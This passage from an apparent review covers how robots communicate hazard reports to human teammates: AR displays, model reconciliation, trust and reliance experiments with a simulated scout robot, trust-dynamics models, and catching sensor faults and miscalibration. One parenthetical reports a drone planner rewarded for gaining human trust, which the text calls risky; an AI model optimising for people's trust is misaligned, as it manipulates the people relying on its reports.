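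*Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (Teymoorianfard, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which the evidence needed for a safety decision is split among a team of simulated robots run by vision-language models. For example, one robot knew that fruit with black dots was spoiled, but only another could see the tomato. Always refusing to proceed would have been right half the time, and one model did little better than that in a bedroom task when the robots talked freely. In a living-room task, another model was right every time if each robot received all the images and facts, so that model could reason well enough once it had the evidence.

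A protocol raised accuracy by up to 42 percentage points by making the robots share what they knew, check visual claims against their own cameras and assess the evidence before voting. The newest models solved the household tasks without the protocol but still struggled in a more complex hospital. These tests support structured exchange in general, but they don't test whether a listener can work out whose left a speaker means by "left".

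Much of Jian's method would suit a human listener. The messages are already in ordinary language, and a clarifying question is just as useful when a person asks it. The bookkeeping is less likely to work with a person, who may settle on one door at once instead of keeping both in mind at 70% and 30%, and will not record which messages they have already counted. The robot therefore cannot rely on the human to keep track of the ambiguity, and would have to prevent it. Jian bans maps and coordinates to test whether the robots understand spatial language, but a robot helping a human has no reason to avoid them.

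### Marking the find in the human's view

Augmented reality (AR) draws the robot's findings directly onto the human's view, usually through a headset, so the human doesn't have to work out whose left is meant. The software must first align the robot's map with the headset's. If the alignment is off by a metre, a warning could appear on the wrong door.

In *Spatially-Grounded Communication for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams* (Luebbers, 2024), 19 people searched a 9-by-5 grid of cardboard boxes for four hidden mines. A virtual drone flew ahead with a sensor that gave false alarms on 10% of empty squares and missed 1% of mines. A headset showed them arrows along a recommended path, a heatmap of the probability of a mine in each square, or both. The heatmap used a logarithmic colour scale because the differences between low probabilities mattered most. The same is true in the chemical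 example, where the human should act differently at a probability of 0.03 than at 0.2.

| Display | Average time to finish | Average time per move |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows | 253 s | 8.6 s |
| Heatmap | 297 s | 10.4 s |
| Both | 237 s | 8.7 s |

Participants finished significantly faster with both displays than with the heatmap alone, and 11 of the 19 would have chosen both for another round. But everyone used the combined display last, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Some participants also missed heatmap changes outside their field of view, so a new danger behind the human may need a sound as well as a colour.

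Luebbers compared AR displays only with each other, so that work doesn't show whether AR is better than an ordinary screen. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) compared an AR headset with a phone that showed the same information. Thirty people, 15 with each display, walked through a cluttered room to places that a robot dog had identified. The researchers paused the task three times to ask them about the robot and the surroundings, including a remote-controlled car, an overhead obstacle and a passer-by.

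At the first pause, 13 of the 15 AR users knew where the robot was relative to them, compared with 7 of the 15 phone users. This result is modest, because it was the only significant difference among the three basic questions about the robot's position and movement. AR did not improve users' understanding of what the robot's movements meant or what it would do next, and there was no significant difference on any of the nine questions about the surroundings.

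Eye tracking suggests why AR users were no more aware of the room. The table shows where people looked, as a share of the time their eyes were fixed on something.

| Where people looked | AR headset | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Map | 35.0% | 64.7% |
| Graphics drawn onto the room | 28.3% | None shown |
| The room itself | 29.8% | 29.4% |

AR users spent much less time on the map, but they spent the time they saved looking at the graphics. Both groups wore the headset, which narrows the field of view, so the phone users may have noticed less of the room than they would have without it.

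Qu and colleagues recommend using such graphics sparingly. For a chemical alarm, a single mark on the dangerous door would show which door the robot means. Marking every door the robot has scanned could distract the human from a leaking drum in the hallway.

### Correcting the human's map

The human can know which door the robot means and still doubt that its advice makes sense. If the robot recommends a five-minute route and the human's map shows a two-minute one, the human may ignore the advice. Telling the human about every change to the building would take too long.

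Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University proposed a solution called model reconciliation. A model here includes the current situation, the goal, and what each action requires, does and costs. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, define an explanation as a set of corrections to the human's model, all of them true in the robot's. The explanation is complete if the robot's plan then has the lowest cost in the human's corrected model:

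cost of robot's plan = cost of cheapest plan

Suppose the human needs to reach a storeroom and has a map made before an earthquake. The human and the robot both know that the route across the courtyard is open and takes five minutes. Their maps differ in four ways.

| Part of the building | Human's map | Robot's map |
|---|---|---|
| Main corridor, a two-minute route | Open | Rubble blocks it |
| Door to the cellar, a four-minute route | Locked | Open |
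| Cellar passage | Dry | Flooded and impassable |
| Roof of the east wing | Intact | Collapsed |

The robot recommends the courtyard. On the human's map, the courtyard takes five minutes and the best route takes two. Once the robot says that rubble blocks the main corridor, the courtyard becomes the best route on the human's map, because the human thinks the cellar door is locked. The robot can therefore explain its recommendation by making only one of the four corrections to the human's map.

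To find it, the robot starts with the human's map, applies corrections and checks after each change whether its own plan is now the best one. Four differences give 16 possible sets of corrections, while 20 give more than a million, and each check requires solving a planning problem. Chakraborti and colleagues shorten the search by first trying corrections that affect the robot's plan or the plan the human would expect. In this example, the robot would start with the correction to the main corridor.

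The smallest explanation can stop being sufficient when the human learns more. If they later find the cellar door open, the cellar becomes a four-minute route on their map and the courtyard no longer looks best, so they may head for a flooded passage. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a stronger, "monotonic" explanation, which remains sufficient whatever other differences the human learns about.

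| What the robot explains | Corrections | Does the courtyard look best? |
|---|---|---|
| Only differences along its own route | 0 | No |
| The smallest complete set: rubble | 1 | Yes, unless the human learns that the cellar door is open |
| The smallest monotonic set: rubble and flood | 2 | Yes, whatever else the human learns |
| Every difference | 4 | Yes |

For a hazard, the second correction is usually worth the extra few seconds. It also protects the human if the robot misjudges what they know, such as when they have already seen that the cellar door is open.

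The same search can explain a warning. "Wear your gear" seems unnecessary to someone who thinks only one building in 50 contains chemicals. Adding the alarm to their model is enough to make the advice sensible.

A follow-up of the same name by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in a mock search and rescue task. In the first part, 22 people played the robot and explained routes to a teammate with an outdated map. The 12 who could say as much as they liked mostly listed every difference between the maps. The 10 asked to say as little as necessary mostly gave the smallest complete explanation, as the algorithm would.

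In the second part, 27 people played the human commander and judged whether the robot's routes were the best available. Those who asked for an explanation usually judged correctly. But people still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when a route was already the best on their own map. The researchers attribute this partly to the scoring, which penalised wrong answers more than requests for explanations, and partly to the difficulty of finding the best route by eye. The theory assumes the human can work out the best plan as well as the robot can, so a correct map may not be enough for someone under pressure.

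A robot can also avoid explaining by choosing a route that the human already expects. The study shows how expensive this can be.

| Robot's route | Average corrections to explain | Average cost of route |
|---|---|---|
| Best on the robot's map | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Best on the human's map | None | 16 |

These averages come from different mixes of maps, so the exact differences mean little. Still, routes that needed no explanation cost almost three times as much as the robot's best routes.

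All of this assumes that the robot knows what is on the human's map. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) drops that assumption. The robot offers an explanation, the human responds, and the robot uses the response to learn about the human's model before trying again.

In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) use the human's question to find where the human's and the robot's beliefs differ. A person using a wheelchair with a robot arm might ask why the arm cannot grasp the greenish cup. A language model then searches the robot's records to check, in order, whether the robot knows that kind of object, whether the action is actually possible, whether the robot has located the object, and whether some condition for the action is missing. The explanation comes from the first check that accounts for the problem.

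The person can also correct the robot. If the robot cannot use a microwave because it has recorded the door as closed, the person can say "But the microwave is open!" and the system changes the record. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes a way for each partner to correct the other, on the grounds that neither is likely to start with a complete model.

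Letting the human overwrite the robot's record is reasonable for a microwave door, which the human can see, but it would be dangerous for a chemical reading. A human who says "but the air is fine" has no evidence beyond what the detector already has, so the robot should keep its reading.

### When the human lacks the concept

The hardest case is a reading the human has no concept for. A gas detector may report a percentage of the lower explosive limit, which is the lowest concentration at which a gas can ignite in air. A reading of 10% means the air at the sensor contains a tenth of that concentration. Someone who has never heard of the limit could easily mistake the reading for a 10% chance of an explosion.

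Model reconciliation does not solve this problem, because the search by Chakraborti and colleagues draws on every fact in either partner's model, including facts that only the robot can express. It would count "the gas is at 10% of its lower explosive limit" and "rubble blocks the corridor" as one correction each, although the human can add only the second to their map.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot teach the human the missing concept through examples. It would present situations as the human observes them, each with a label that translates the robot's representation into the human's terms. This could help a human who lacks the robot's sensors, or one who can sense the same things but doesn't know how to use them. If each is missing something, they could take turns teaching each other. Bobu and colleagues offer this as a direction for research and have not tested it.

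Examples should work best when the quantity leaves some trace that a person can perceive. A human who sees a room with a hissing valve and a closed window labelled "60%", and then the same room with the window open labelled "5%", can learn how ventilation affects the gas. If the gas is invisible and odourless and nothing else in the room changes with it, the human can learn only from coincidences. For example, if most of the high readings happened to come from cellars, the human might conclude that cellars are dangerous.

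An AR display could supply the missing trace by colouring the air according to the reading. The mine search shows that people can use colours for something they cannot sense, but they already knew what a mine was and what "likely" meant. With an unfamiliar quantity, the human would also have to learn what each colour implies, such as whether a spark would be dangerous at that level.

The robot could check whether the lesson worked by describing a level not among the examples and asking the human what they would do. Until the human can answer correctly, the robot should send a recommendation with a consequence the human already understands, such as "stay out, because a spark could set off an explosion".

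## How people act on a robot's report

A human can understand a report exactly as the robot meant it and still use it badly. The robot is sometimes wrong, and the human at the door has to judge whether this is one of those times. In the running example, a threshold of 0.05 determines the right choice, but few people do the calculation. Experiments show how people decide instead, and how much the content of the report affects their decisions.

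### A scout with a broken camera

The running example comes from a simulated mission that Wang, Pynadath and Hill used in an early test of this problem, *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (2016). They recruited 160 people online and analysed the results of 140. Each person carried out three missions of eight buildings with one version of the robot, and rated their trust in its ability from 1 to 7 after each mission.

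For about half the participants, the robot was always right. For the rest, its camera could not detect armed gunmen. Its chemical sensor and microphone still worked, so its only mistakes were declaring buildings safe when there were gunmen inside. It did this in about one building in six, and participants found out when they walked in.

Every robot gave a verdict, such as "I think the place is safe", and some gave nothing else. Others added the readings from all three sensors, for example that the camera had detected no gunmen and the microphone had picked up a friendly conversation. The remaining robots added a confidence, such as 78%, which was the robot's own probability that its verdict was right. It dropped when the microphone and the camera disagreed.

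| What the faulty robot sent | Missions completed | Correct decisions | Reports followed | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 52% | 72% | 74% | 4.31 |
| Verdict and three sensor readings | 94% | 87% | 82% | 6.07 |
| Verdict and confidence | 97% | 92% | 85% | 6.15 |

Both kinds of explanation significantly improved mission success, decisions and trust, and neither was significantly better. With the perfect robot, explanations made no significant difference. People who got only the robot's verdicts followed 93% of them and completed 77% of their missions. They could not know the robot was perfect, and ignoring one correct warning could kill them.

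Missing data could make the explanations look more effective than they were. In their companion paper from the same year, Wang and colleagues report that all the participants they excluded for incomplete data had received explanations. They had assigned 25 people to each of the two groups in which the faulty robot gave three readings or a confidence level, but only 18 and 19 remained. Even if everyone missing had failed every mission, the success rates would have been about 67% and 74%, still well above 52%.

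### Why readings from two sensors did not help

The companion paper analyses 202 people and includes a version of the robot that reported readings from only the chemical sensor and the camera. With the faulty robot, people who received these readings completed 43% of their missions, no better than people who received only a verdict, who completed 52%. The two papers give almost identical averages for the groups they have in common, so they evidently share data and count as one experiment.

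The two readings failed because the human could not use them to decide what to do. A camera that can never detect gunmen reports "no gunmen" whether or not any are there, so its report is not evidence either way. A participant who worked out that the camera was broken still couldn't tell which of the "safe" buildings were dangerous. The only protection was to wear gear everywhere, which made the robot pointless.

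The microphone solved this problem. If the camera detected nothing but the microphone picked up a suspicious conversation, the participant had a reason to put on gear in that building. The robot's stated confidence could provide the same reason in a single number, because the robot had already combined the sensor readings.

The two-sensor and three-sensor groups differed in more than the number of sensors. The two-sensor group took part in an earlier round, and their robot also told them when to wear gear and that it would slow them down. Wang and colleagues cut those sentences from the later messages to shorten them. A few extra words probably can't account for a gap of 51 percentage points, but the microphone may not be the only cause.

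### Over-reliance and under-reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use advice from AI. It defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Many studies report only the compliance rate (how often people agree with the AI), which measures neither over-reliance nor under-reliance.

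Suppose a robot gives 100 reports, of which 80 are right. Three people each follow 80 of them.

| Person | Correct reports followed | Wrong reports followed | Compliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores exactly the wrong ones | 80 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| Ignores one in five at random | 64 | 16 | 80% | 68% |
| Ignores only correct ones | 60 | 20 | 80% | 60% |

All three comply with the robot at a rate that matches its reliability, but one never makes a mistake and another accepts every error the robot makes.

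When a study also reports the share of correct decisions, the two kinds of error can be separated. Let e be the share of reports that are wrong, C the compliance rate and K the share of correct decisions. If there are only two possible actions, ignoring a wrong report is always a correct decision, so

share of wrong reports followed = 1/2 + (C − K) / 2e

share of correct reports followed = (C + K − e) / 2(1 − e)

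Applying this to the faulty robot, with e at one in six, gives the following estimates.

| What the faulty robot sent | Wrong reports followed (over-reliance) | Correct reports ignored (under-reliance) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 57% | 22% |
| Two sensor readings | 59% | 19% |
| Three sensor readings | 34% | 9% |
| Confidence | 28% | 4% |

The figures are approximate, because people who died had to search the town again and so met some buildings more than once. With the better explanations, people followed many more of the correct reports and about half as many of the wrong ones. The overall compliance rate doesn't show this effect, because it rose only slightly and the change was not statistically significant.

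People can also comply more because the robot recommends what they already want. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 24 people searched 40 sites per mission while a drone advised them whether to send in an armoured robot first. One version of the drone had fixed priorities for saving time and protecting health. Another learned each person's priorities and adopted them. People agreed with the fixed drone at 28 of the 40 sites and with the adaptive one at 36, and their average trust rose from 0.42 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team's performance, scored by each person's stated priorities, did not change significantly. In a companion experiment with 30 people, the drone started with a good estimate of what most people wanted, and people agreed with it at about 36 of 40 sites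 whether or not it adapted.

The standard definitions are also flawed, because they judge each decision by how it turned out. In the running example, a human who follows every report in 100 buildings wears gear for 8 false alarms and walks unprotected into 2 dangerous buildings that the sensor missed. By definition, these are ten cases of over-reliance. Yet the human made the best available choice every time, since nothing distinguished those ten reports from the correct ones. Over-reliance is a fair criticism only if the human had some clue that the report was wrong, such as low confidence or a conflicting sound from the microphone.

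In most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis review, people decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards. Researchers can then count how often people correct a mistake after good advice, and how often they keep a right answer despite bad advice. This works well when people have their own opinion, but a human outside an unscanned building has only the prior, so their first decision would be the same at every door.

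### Trusting a robot that is still broken

Explanations raised trust in the faulty robot from 4.31 to more than 6, although its camera had not improved. The perfect robot scored between 6.18 and 6.57, depending on what it sent. People therefore rated the faulty robot, which was wrong in one building in six, nearly as able as the perfect one when it gave explanations.

Wang and colleagues cite an earlier reason to worry about this. In an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, people trusted an unreliable system more after learning why it might make mistakes. They excused its mistakes because of the explanation, even though it came before the task and couldn't help them spot any. Wang and colleagues reply that their robot gave an explanation with each report, which helped people decide when to disregard the report, so the explanations made the robot more useful and people were right to value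 it more.

The two-sensor group supports this reply. The readings in that group were also an explanation, but an unhelpful one, and trust stayed at 4.28. If explanations simply made people feel better about the robot, trust should have risen in this group too.

The reply explains the higher rating, but there is still a danger that people will trust the robot as much on a mission where it does not state its confidence. The survey asked about the robot's ability, and people seem to have judged that ability by the quality of its messages, so they might carry their trust over. They also rated their understanding of how the robot made decisions at 5.51 when it stated a confidence and 3.66 when it gave only a verdict, although a percentage does not explain how the robot reached its verdict.

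A later analysis, *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations* (2017), suggests that trust in the robot is more closely related to making correct decisions than to following its recommendations. After the third mission, trust had a correlation of 0.54 with the share of decisions a person got right and 0.28 with the share of recommendations they followed. The people who trusted the robot most had ignored it when it was wrong and then followed its next report. People who followed it into danger did not trust it much afterwards. The analysis covers 105 people and appears to reuse the 2016 data. It is unclear exactly whose behaviour it covers, because the paper describes the faulty robot, but three of its four group sizes match the groups that had the perfect one.

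### The same number, used well and badly

Two years later, in *Is It My Looks?*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2018) repeated their test with 61 new participants, all students at a military school. The students carried out eight missions and believed that they had a different robot each time. Half the robots stated their confidence. Each mission had 15 buildings and a ten-minute limit, and the robot was wrong about three of the buildings.

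Neither always wearing gear nor never wearing it could work. Putting gear on and taking it off took 40 seconds per building, so wearing it everywhere used up the full ten minutes. Four of the buildings were dangerous, and each injury added three minutes, so never wearing gear added at least twelve minutes.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
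| Reports followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Score for naming the faulty part (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.28 |

People more often followed the robot they trusted less. By the formulas above, those who heard only verdicts followed essentially all of the wrong reports. When the robot stated its confidence, people followed only about a third of the wrong reports, and the share of correct reports they ignored fell from 14% to 10%. This supports the main 2016 result with new participants and a different design, although the same group ran both experiments on the same software.

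The last row shows a drawback of reporting a confidence, since people who heard one were worse at working out which part of the robot was broken. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who didn't hear one had to puzzle over the robot's mistakes, while the others could go by the number. A team that has to repair the robot, or decide what else to use it for, would need the sensor readings as well.

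In *Clustering Behavior to Recognize Subjective Beliefs in Human-Agent Teams*, Pynadath, Wang and colleagues (2018) examined individual decisions in what appears to be the same experiment. Every participant met the same dangers in the same order, so the researchers could write each mission as a sequence of 15 choices to follow or ignore the robot. They then matched each sequence to the closest of four common patterns.

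| Closest pattern | Missions, verdict only | Missions, verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Follow every report | 160 | 10 |
| Make every decision correctly | 9 | 146 |
| Follow only very confident reports | 1 | 58 |
| Never wear gear | 76 | 34 |

Nobody got a whole mission right when the robot gave only a verdict, and the nine people who came close were lucky. When the robot gave its confidence, people made no mistakes in 108 of the 146 missions in the second row.

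The second mission shows why the robot's confidence figure was so helpful. The robot's three wrong "safe" verdicts each had a confidence of 63%, while its correct ones had 96% or 97%. Wearing gear used up 40 seconds and an injury used up 180, so gear was worth wearing whenever the probability of danger was above 40/180, or 22%. A "safe" verdict at 63% leaves a 37% chance of danger, which is high enough to justify gear, while one at 97% leaves only 3%.

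The 58 missions in the third row show how people misread the robot's confidence. In the second mission, the robot called one building unsafe with 86% confidence. People who followed only very confident reports ignored this one and went in without gear. They treated middling confidence as a reason to do the opposite of what the robot advised. The correct rule is to wear gear after nearly any "unsafe" verdict, and after a "safe" verdict if the confidence is below 78%.

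A robot could avoid the confusion by always stating the probability of danger. The three reports would then be 37%, 86% and 3%, and the human would need only one threshold.

Some of the benefit of stating a confidence in these experiments came from letting people correct a poorly chosen verdict. The robot reported the three buildings at 63% as safe, which was the more likely state, although treating them as unsafe was the better action. If it had compared its own probability with the 22% threshold, it would have reported them as unsafe, and none of its verdicts in that mission would have been wrong. A well-chosen recommendation might have worked nearly as well as a stated confidence, but neither the 2016 nor the 2018 experiments tested one.

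Other features of the robot mattered little. When the robot admitted a mistake and promised to learn from it, this had no significant effect overall. A robot that looked like a dog earned less trust than a mechanical-looking one in the first mission, but the difference disappeared from the second mission on.

Three participants never wore gear in any of the missions where the robot stated its confidence. Pynadath and colleagues think that waiting for the gear bothered these participants more than a simulated injury did. All such studies have this limit, since people facing real gunmen would presumably be more patient.

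### Words and numbers

The designers of the scout's messages drew on older research about how people handle risk. One survey of that research, which Wang and colleagues cite, found that people like to receive probabilities as numbers but tend to pass them on in words. In a study of medical choices, people decided better when they read "67%" than when they read "2 out of 3", even though they said they preferred words. In another study, people gave numbers less weight when an anecdote came with them.

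Words are often too coarse for a decision with a low threshold. "Probably safe" fairly describes both a building with a 3% chance of chemicals and one with a 20% chance, but people need protective gear only in the second.

Showing people the AI's uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance in the one study of this method that Raees and Papangelis list. This result need not contradict the scouting experiments. A confidence level can improve decisions only if it differs between right and wrong reports, and if people know what level should change their action. The scouting robot's confidence separated right reports from wrong ones almost perfectly, and participants could learn by trial and error over several missions what level should change their action.

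### How trust changes over a hundred reports

A person who works with the same robot all day has its record to go by as well as its latest message. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, model how that record turns into trust. They treat trust as a number between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe an uncertain proportion. It has two parameters, α and β, which work as running totals of good and bad experiences. The predicted trust is

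trust = α / (α + β)

α rises by w_s when the robot succeeds, and β rises by w_f when it fails. Each person has their own weights and starting totals. For most people in the data, w_f is larger, so a failure usually moves trust more than a success does.

Suppose someone starts with α = 60 and β = 40, and has weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure.

| Stage | Trust | After one more success | After one more failure |
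|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reports | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.400 |
| After 90 successes and 10 failures | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.759 |

A failure on the first report costs 0.2 of trust, but the same failure after 100 reports costs less than 0.02. If the robot's reliability r stays constant, trust settles at

r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

For a robot that is right 90% of the time, trust ends up at 0.78. This is below the robot's true reliability because failures count more than successes.

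Stable trust is useful while the robot's ability stays the same, but risky if the robot breaks. Suppose the camera fails after the hundredth report and every later report is wrong. It would take 27 wrong reports to bring this person's trust below 0.5, whereas one would have been enough at the start. Guo and Yang assume that the robot's ability stays constant, and they acknowledge that the model needs testing on robots that change.

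Guo and Yang tested their model on data from an earlier experiment in which 39 people steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' images for threats. The drones' detector was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and people rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, the model used data from the other 38 people, plus that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. The researchers had removed some behavioural inputs from the older models so that all three used the same data, which may have put the older two at a disadvantage. When the new model was given a rating only every 25 trials, its error rose to 0.085.

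The model leaves open what counts as a failure. In an experiment by Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, 45 people searched 100 houses while a drone advised them whether to send in an armoured vehicle first. The researchers counted the advice as a success if following it gave a better result in that house than ignoring it would have. Trust tended to rise after successes and fall after failures, and the model predicted it with a typical error of 0.127. (The drone's planner also rewarded the drone for gaining trust, a design with risks of its own.)

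People naturally judge advice by its result, which lowers their trust in good warnings about rare dangers. In the safer district, where one building in 50 contains chemicals, 98 out of 116 alarms are false, but the human should still wear gear after each one. If a person with the weights above kept a separate tally for alarms, their trust in alarms would settle at about 0.07, and they would end up ignoring warnings that are all worth heeding. A robot might slow this decline by adding that only about one alarm in six is real and that the gear is worth wearing anyway, so that the human expects false alarms.

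### Differences between people

Both drone studies found the same three types of people. "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust gradually, roughly as the model predicts. "Oscillators" had sharp swings in trust, and "disbelievers" reported low trust whatever the drone did. In the earlier data, four of the 39 participants almost always gave ratings near the bottom of the scale.

In the experiment with 100 houses, Bhat and colleagues also looked for traits that might identify each type in advance. Disbelievers had expected less of automation before they started, and they were less extroverted than oscillators. By the end, oscillators were more frustrated than Bayesian decision makers. The findings about personality are tentative, because only 45 people fell into the three types and many traits were tested. The link with expectations is more plausible, and a team can act on it more easily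 by asking people beforehand what they expect of the robot.

Trust also passes from one person to another. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, had 15 pairs of people search for threats with two drones, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%. After each session, people told their partner how much they trusted the drone they had just used. In the model, hearing a partner's rating changes a person's running totals by

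weight × trust in the partner × difference between the two ratings

If Ana trusts a drone at 0.5, her partner rates it 0.9, and she trusts her partner at 0.8, a weight of 20 adds 20 × 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 6.4 to her α. Including the partner's opinion reduced the model's error from 0.085 to 0.057 for the better drone, and from 0.107 to 0.082 for the worse one. The comparison favours the fuller model, which had two extra weights to fit to the same ratings it was scored on. Still, a rescue worker who takes over a robot from a colleague will probably adopt some of the colleague's opinion of it.

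Most of these studies used simulated robots, but *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues, 2024) used two real wheeled robots, which researchers secretly controlled. Twenty-two people, most of them members of the public, worked with the robots to look for imaginary gas leaks. For half the participants, the robots stopped responding for three minutes. A message warned of a possible communications problem, and another announced when the link was back, but these participants still trusted the robots less at the end than the others did. The robots had not reported anything false, so silence alone can damage trust even when people have an explanation for it.

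### A test with experts and real AI

The scouting experiments used a simulated robot and mostly untrained people. Much of the later research has similar limits. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 relied on novices and seven used simulated AI. Attempts to improve reliance had mixed results in the review. Making people think before they accept advice helped, as did giving them a second opinion. Several kinds of explanation had no effect, and in other studies explanations increased over-reliance.

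*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding test, a quiz tournament that paired 23 experienced players with 16 AI agents over 24 matches. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well out of date, and their accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%.

In one part of each match, the AI teammates could answer on their own, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. The players could mute an AI for the rest of the game. Muting helped eight of the nine teams, and teams gained 79% of the points that perfect muting would have gained. But 73% of muting decisions came later than they should have, when the AI could already have lost the team points. People make the same mistake when they keep following a robot after its sensor breaks.

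In the other part, the players agreed on an answer and then saw answers from two AI agents, each with a confidence level and an explanation. They could keep their answer, adopt one of the agents' answers or come up with a new one. Teams with AI did better than the people or the AI alone. The teams gave up a right answer for a wrong AI suggestion in 1.7% of cases, and missed 3.9% of the chances to adopt a correct one.

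Under-reliance was far higher, at 64.5%, when one of the two AI agents repeated the players' own wrong answer. The players took the agreement as confirmation and disregarded the other agent, which was right. A person who expects a building to be safe could similarly believe a robot that reports "clear" and disregard another that reports "alarm".

The tournament supports one half of the 2016 result. Explanations that pointed to specific clues in the question made players 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer, much as the microphone reading gave people a reason to doubt the camera. However, inaccurate explanations sometimes convinced players too. Players responded to quotations and surface similarity to the question, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right.

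The benefit of a stated confidence did not carry over to the quiz. When the players and an AI disagreed, choosing an answer by the AI's confidence was hardly better than chance. For example, one agent was 93% confident that the element midway between boron and fluorine is carbon, while another was 87% confident of the right answer, nitrogen, so going by the higher number would have given the players the wrong answer. A scouting participant could learn within a few buildings that 63% meant trouble and 97% did not, but the quiz players had no such rule to learn.

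## Honest reports that are wrong, and how to catch them

A stated confidence helps the human only if the number is accurate. The quiz agent that was 93% confident in carbon was wrong, and a scouting robot can make the same kind of mistake while reporting exactly what it believes. Such a mistake is harder to notice than a lost message, because the human can be cautious when no report comes, but a sincere error is worded the same way as a correct report.

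Suppose the robot believes that its chemical detector catches 90% of dangers, but dust has clogged the inlet and the detector now catches only 50%. It still gives false alarms in 10% of clean buildings. After a clear reading, the robot reports a 2.7% risk. The true figure is

P(danger | clear) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.10 / 0.82 ≈ 0.12

The human compares 2.7% with the threshold of 5% and goes in unprotected, although a risk of 12% calls for gear.

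| Per 100 buildings | Alarms | Unprotected entries into dangerous buildings | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector catches 90% | 26 | 2 | 66 |
| Detector catches 50% | 18 | 10 | 218 |
| No robot, always wear gear | None | 0 | 100 |

The robot used to cut the team's losses by a third, and now it more than doubles them. A smaller fault would also do harm, because a clear reading no longer justifies leaving the gear off once the detector catches fewer than about 81% of dangers.

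### A sensor that has failed

A detector stuck on "clear" provides no evidence at all. The risk stays at 20% in every building while the robot keeps reporting 2.7%.

The robot can look for such failures in its own data. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes a monitor for a two-armed robot. The monitor scores how unusual each run is and compares the score with those from normal runs. With a 5% limit on false alarms, it flags any run that is more unusual than 95% of the normal ones. The method needs no examples of failures, which are hard to collect, but it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch any particular share of real failures.

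A similar monitor for the chemical detector could count clear readings in a row. A working detector gives a clear reading in 74% of buildings, so the chance of ten in a row is 0.74^10, or about 5%. The monitor would flag a stuck detector at the tenth building. By then, the human would on average have walked into two dangerous buildings without gear.

A fault is harder to spot when the detector still catches half of the dangerous buildings. It gives about 18 alarms per 100 buildings instead of 26, but a detector that is working properly would also give 18 in a district where one building in ten is dangerous. The alarm count alone can't show whether the sensor has got worse or the district is safer.

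The paper on the two-armed robot also warns that hardware wear, sensor drift and changed surroundings alter what normal data look like, so the promised false-alarm rate may not hold in the field. Refitting the monitor could help, but if the new data come from a drifting sensor, the drift would then count as normal.

A more direct check is to hold a harmless test gas to the inlet before each mission. This would expose a stuck detector, but one that misses only faint or unfamiliar chemicals would still pass.

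### Measuring calibration

Sometimes the sensor works as built, but the robot's figure for the sensor's accuracy is wrong. For example, the manufacturer may have measured the 90% accuracy in clean laboratory air. People can catch this error by comparing the robot's stated probabilities with what happened.

*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) defines calibration for robots whose models turn images and instructions into movements. If C is the robot's stated confidence and Y is 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, a perfectly calibrated robot satisfies

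P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c, for every c

A calibrated robot completes 80% of the tasks it attempts with 80% confidence. Likewise, 80% of the claims it makes about the world with 80% confidence are true.

To measure calibration, a team groups past claims by stated probability and compares each group's average stated probability with the fraction of its claims that were true. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. The following results are for the clogged detector in 100 buildings.

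| Reading | Buildings | Stated risk | Share in fact dangerous | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 82 | 2.7% | 12.2% | 9.5 points |
| Alarm | 18 | 69.2% | 55.6% | 13.7 points |

The expected calibration error is about 10 percentage points. The larger gap, after alarms, does no harm because the human should wear gear at either 56% or 69%. The smaller gap puts people in danger. A team should therefore check the gap near its own decision threshold as well as the average.

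Good calibration doesn't make a robot useful either. A robot that reports a 20% risk for every building in this district is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the human no reason to treat one building differently from another.

The paper tests two corrections that require few resources. Prompt ensembles average the confidence over several wordings of the same instruction. Platt scaling fits a curve that converts raw confidence into the success rate seen in past trials. The curve is reliable only if those trials match current conditions, so if the team recorded its outcomes before the dust got in, the corrected figure will still be 2.7%.

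### Sets of answers with a guaranteed error rate

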